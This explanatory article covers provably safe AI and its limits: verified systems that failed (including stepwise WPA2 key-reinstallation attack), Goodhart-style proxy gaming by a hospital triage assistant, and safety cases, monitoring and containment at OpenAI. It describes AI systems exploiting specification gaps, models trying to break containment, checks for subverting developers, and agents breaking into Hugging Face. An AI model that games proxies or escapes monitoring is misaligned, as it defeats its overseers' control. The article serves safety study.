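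In 2023, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, had made the stronger claim that provably safe systems are "the only path to controllable AGI" (AI that matches people at most tasks). They want engineers to start with sensors, memory and processors that reveal any tampering and have physics-based proofs of correct behaviour, then build larger systems whose proofs depend on those of their parts. Dalrymple and colleagues treat guaranteed safety as one approach in a portfolio, and accept that it may not be the only route to quantitative guarantees.

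Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, backed the idea with £59 million in a programme called Safeguarded AI. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" that would check an AI system's actions against a world model and a specification before allowing them in a setting such as a power grid.

### How proved systems have failed

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined Verdi, Chapar and Microsoft's IronFleet, three distributed systems (in which several computers cooperate over a network) that other researchers had formally verified. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the layer that sends messages over the network, and some were in the specifications and the verification tools.

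Chapar's proof assumed that the network never delivers a message twice. Real networks sometimes do, which could make the stored data inconsistent. IronFleet's specification did not require the service to carry out each request exactly once, so a version that sometimes carried out a request twice could have passed verification. Carrying out a request twice would be serious if it was a bank transfer.

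WPA2, the security standard for most Wi-Fi networks at the time, is a clearer case of an incomplete specification. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a key. In 2005 researchers at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both devices. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to attack the encryption without learning the key:

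1. The attacker stops the laptop's last message from reaching the router.
2. The router concludes that its own previous message got lost, and sends it again.
3. The laptop installs the same key a second time, which resets its packet counter.
4. The laptop encrypts new data with a stream of bits that it has already used.

Reusing the bits is dangerous because an eavesdropper who can guess one message can work out another encrypted with the same bits. The encryption compares each bit of the message with a bit of the stream, and outputs 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. If the stream is 1011, the messages 0110 and 0011 become 1101 and 1000. An eavesdropper who compares those two results in the same way gets 0101, the same result as comparing the original messages, because the stream cancels out.

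During the attack, the key stayed secret and the devices had confirmed each other's identity, so both properties proved in 2005 still held. The proof did not cover when a device should install the key, so it did not rule out installing it twice. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software updates, and in 2020 Cas Cremers and colleagues published a proof for a more detailed model that includes key installation.

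Attackers can also exploit the physical properties of hardware, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that people have hacked formally verified systems this way. In some memory chips, for example, reading one row of cells many times in quick succession can flip bits in the next row. This is one reason Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that start with the hardware.

The duplicated messages and flipped bits exposed errors in a world model, and engineers can detect such errors by comparing the model with what happens. The missing requirements in IronFleet and WPA2 are harder to detect that way, because nothing the system does conflicts with the theorem. Experts wrote both specifications, using terms far less vague than "harm".

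### A proxy that works until someone maximises it

Hardly anyone would trigger the WPA2 flaw without searching for it. An AI system that learns or plans to score well against a specification carries out a similar search, whether or not anyone intends it to.

Suppose the hospital wants as many emergency patients as possible to get treatment in time, but measures only the share of emergencies for which the assistant pages a doctor. The assistant pages doctors about the most alarming cases first, and every five extra pages an hour halve the share of emergencies it misses. Doctors who get too many pages start to ignore them, so each extra page an hour lowers the chance of a timely response by 2.5 percentage points.

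| Pages per hour | Emergencies paged (the proxy) | Chance that a doctor responds in time | Emergencies treated in time (the target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 87.5% | 44% |
| 10 | 75% | 75% | 56% |
| 20 | 94% | 50% | 47% |
| 40 | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

Up to ten pages an hour, improving the proxy also improves the target. A hospital that collected data only in this range would find the proxy excellent. The target peaks at about 57%, between 11 and 12 pages an hour, and then falls while the proxy continues to rise. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good one when people optimize for it.

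Replacing the score with a pass mark helps if the mark is modest. An assistant required to page a doctor about 75% of emergencies can do so with ten pages an hour and then has no reason to send more. Dalrymple and colleagues rule out unbounded scores in safety specifications for this reason. A stricter mark of 99% would require at least 33 pages an hour, and only about 17% of emergencies would get treatment in time. Even the 75% mark permits 40 pages an hour, so a proof that the assistant meets it does not show how many pages the assistant sends. That number depends on whatever else its training rewards.

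Joar Skalse, the joint lead author of the guaranteed safe AI paper, and other colleagues studied proxies mathematically in 2022. They call a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour raises the average proxy score while lowering the average true score. A small example shows how demanding it is to avoid this:

| What the assistant does | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the patient | 0 | 0 |
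| Tells a nurse | 1 | 2 |
| Pages a doctor | 3 | 3 |

The proxy ranks the three actions correctly but can still misrank mixtures of them. An assistant that ignores half its patients and pages a doctor about the other half averages 1.5 on both the proxy and the true score. If it switches to always telling a nurse, its proxy score rises to 2 and its true score falls to 1. Skalse and colleagues proved that when a system may mix its actions in any proportions, a proxy can rule out such switches only if it is constant, rewarding everything equally, or ranks all mixtures exactly as the true score does. The only other exception is a constant true score, which no switch can lower. Useful proxies that rule out such switches do exist when the system has only a finite set of behaviours to choose from.

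The theorem shows that a harmful switch exists, but not that training will end there. In the example, an assistant that fully maximised the proxy would always page a doctor, which also has the highest true value. In a 2020 paper, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell had addressed where optimisation ends. In their model, people care about several features of the world, the proxy mentions only some of them, and all of them compete for limited resources. They found conditions under which continuing to optimise the proxy makes people worse off without limit, because the system takes resources from whatever the proxy omits. In the hospital, the proxy might omit doctors' attention and the care of patients who are not emergencies. They propose letting the proxy refer to the whole state of the world, or letting people update it as they see the results.

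Learning the specification from human choices doesn't remove the problem. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data, for most kinds of data, would fit several accounts of what people want. An optimiser may then find cases where those accounts conflict.

A model trained on a verifier's feedback can learn to exploit gaps in the specification. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes using such feedback as a reward when training a language model to write programs that describe an environment. Each reward would rest on a formal check, which is better than rewarding programs that only look right. But if a specification for sorting accepts an empty list whatever the input, training would reward the model for writing a program that always returns an empty list.

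### Two kinds of error

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how much an unreliable world model weakens a proof. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the proof covers n steps. The system then meets its specification with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

The formula assumes that the model is right at each step with probability at least 1 − ε. If it is right at all n steps, the theorem applies to the real system. With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, the formula gives 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The triage assistant checks its patients every four minutes, so it reaches 1,000 steps in less than three days. To keep the figure above 99% for that long, the model could be wrong only about once in 100,000 steps.

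The 0.37 is a minimum, because a wrong model does not always lead to a violation. But multiplying the probabilities assumes that the chance of an error stays below ε after any run of correct steps. Without that assumption, the chances of error must be added instead. A thousand chances of 0.001 add up to 1, so the guaranteed minimum would be zero. When ε is 0.00001, both methods give about 0.99.

Engineers can at least try to measure ε. If the world model predicts that a page takes up to two minutes and the hospital's records show one that took three, the model was wrong. Delgrange describes ways to estimate these errors in world models that an agent learns from experience, and to give the verifier a running measure of the model's reliability. He says current methods tend to assume that the data always come from the same situations or that the agent has explored everything.

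Delgrange's example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. It learns its world model mostly in the main corridor, then identifies a rarely used shortcut as a better route. The model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the robot has never encountered the forklifts there. An error rate measured in the corridor does not apply to the shortcut, and the robot chose the shortcut because of the model's predictions about it. He wants the verifier to mark such a route as uncertified until the robot has more data.

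No one knows a comparable ε for specification errors. Measuring it would require comparing the formula's verdicts with the correct ones, which sensors do not record. Clinicians could review 1,000 past cases and find that the formula was wrong in ten. If they disagree, each will produce a different number. Even if they all agree on 1%, substituting 0.01 for ε would be a mistake.

One reason is that errors in a specification are systematic. A patient with a ruptured artery and a normal warning score gets the same wrong result at every check, as does any similar patient.

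The error rate also depends on what the system does, and the clinicians' 1% described the old system. Suppose the formula counts an emergency as handled when a page arrives on a doctor's phone, and the ten mistakes in the past cases were pages to doctors who had gone home. An assistant that learns to make pages arrive faster might send most of them to off-duty doctors, whose phones are rarely busy. The error rate would then rise from 1% to more than half under the same formula.

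Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using a probability distribution over several specifications, but this helps only if one of the candidates is right. If, under every candidate, a hospital page counts as handled when it reaches a phone, the distribution assigns no probability to a specification that requires a doctor to be on duty.

A cautious designer can make a world model more permissive, as engineers do for device drivers, and can likewise make a specification stricter. Dalrymple and colleagues list such conservative specifications among their options, including one that removes any incentive for an AI to influence the outside world. That may suit a system that only proves theorems, but a triage assistant has to influence the outside world, and a stricter duty to page doctors produces more needless pages.

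### Critics and replies

Some critics doubt that proofs of this kind can establish much about the physical world. In a 2024 talk, "Formal Verification is Overrated", Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic argued that a proof about a model doesn't cover what the model omits. Proponents reply that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They add that the model can include its own uncertainty, as in the (1 − ε)ⁿ calculation. This is a good reason to prefer explicit models to hidden assumptions. But an explicit assumption can still be false, and a system with a calculated minimum probability of 0.37 is hardly "guaranteed safe" in the ordinary sense.

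DNA synthesis is one of the main points of dispute. Critics argue that nobody can prove that a synthesis machine will never make a harmful sequence, because this would require predicting what any sequence could do inside a human body. Defenders respond that the proposal is narrower than that. The guaranteed safe AI paper supports both sides. It proposes machines that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens", which a check against a fixed list might achieve. But in its worked example, the machine must reject any sequence that people could use to produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other substances that damage health. Checking against a fixed list is feasible but would miss any pathogen not yet on it. To cover new pathogens as well, the broader specification needs a model of biology that does not exist.

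Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI must be able to predict the world to carry out complicated plans reliably, so if AI becomes dangerous in this way, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is not fully convincing, because a planner only needs to predict the results of one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do.

Researchers also disagree about how much AI will help. Dalrymple and colleagues propose training a system that interacts only with a theorem prover and adds to a library of formal mathematics, so that it can automate proofs while learning little about the outside world. Critics accept that AI will speed up proofs but expect the hardest work to be modelling the world and writing the specification. A prover that knows only mathematics and computer science would be of limited use for either. Dalrymple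 and colleagues separately suggest having AI systems criticise draft specifications and find cases in which two candidates differ, much as TiCoder does with programs.

Proponents also hope that governments and companies that distrust one another could rely on the same proofs. They compare this with nuclear treaties, which depended partly on each side being able to verify what the other was doing. A program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. Critics answer that the buyer of a DNA synthesiser must also know that the machine on her bench is the one in the proof, with no hidden components or manufacturing defects. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that reveals tampering and erases its secret keys. That would reduce the inspection needed, but somebody would still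 have to confirm that the hardware is genuine.

The two sides disagree less about modest targets. Dalrymple and colleagues expect early benefits from computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials and from chips that work only in certain places or for a limited time. They also recommend monitoring a system while it runs and switching to a trustworthy backup when the world model appears to be wrong. A self-driving car, for example, needs a backup because it can't just turn off its controller on a motorway.

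### A proof as one part of a safety case

Engineers in other industries rarely rely on a proof alone. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommend that AI developers write safety cases, which are already common in aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define it as a defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Under both definitions, people must decide how safe is safe enough and defend that decision.

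For the triage assistant, the argument might depend on five claims:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The assistant pages a doctor within ten minutes of every flagged message | Formal proof |
| The classifier misses fewer than 1% of emergencies | A random sample that clinicians have labelled |
| The paging network works as the world model assumes | Delivery records and regular tests |
| Ten minutes is soon enough | Clinical data and the clinicians' judgement |
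| Doctors respond to the pages | Monitoring after the assistant goes into service |

Suppose the hospital gives each of the five claims a 5% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most 25%, so the whole argument has at least a 75% chance of holding. If the proof makes the first claim certain, this minimum rises to 80%. Checking the proof again would not raise it further, but better evidence that ten minutes is soon enough would. The specification gap affects the overall argument through the fourth and fifth claims, which the proof does not address.

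In September 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI applied the idea to the training of frontier models in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes that developers complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

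An article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes OpenAI's review process. The documentation must cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the developer contains the model and how it monitors the model. Another member of the team then writes a dissent report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team must respond. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each have a veto. OpenAI must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to deployment, according to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*.

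None of the safeguards in these accounts is a mathematical proof, but one of them would suit formal verification. According to 卜, a training run must pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time. In the notation of the triage formula, with T as the time limit, this is

G(alert → F≤T (acknowledged ∨ paused))

where ∨ means "or". An engineer could model the alert software and try to prove the formula. The proof would rule out a fault that leaves an unanswered alert waiting while the run continues. It would not show that the monitor raises an alert whenever the model misbehaves, since that depends on a learned predicate. And an employee who acknowledged every alert without reading it would satisfy the formula, as the assistant that paged a doctor about everyone satisfied the original one.

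By November OpenAI was describing safety cases as a process it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company uses several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. During training, when OpenAI is least certain that a model is aligned, it relies more on containment and monitoring, and it considers live internet access irresponsible at that stage. It also tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out, which is closer to facing a determined attacker than random trials are.

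Outside organisations will assess some of the claims. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November and described their work as complementing its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers, whether tests can provoke subversion, whether models have attempted it inside OpenAI, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. The answers to all four questions depend on what counts as subversion. Apollo can publish unfavourable conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less access than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

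OpenAI has proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as one common benchmark. Perplexity has an exact definition, but it is a proxy for what a model can do. A developer could stay within a perplexity limit while further training made its model better at acting on its own, so the other evaluations OpenAI wants to use alongside perplexity would have to detect that improvement.
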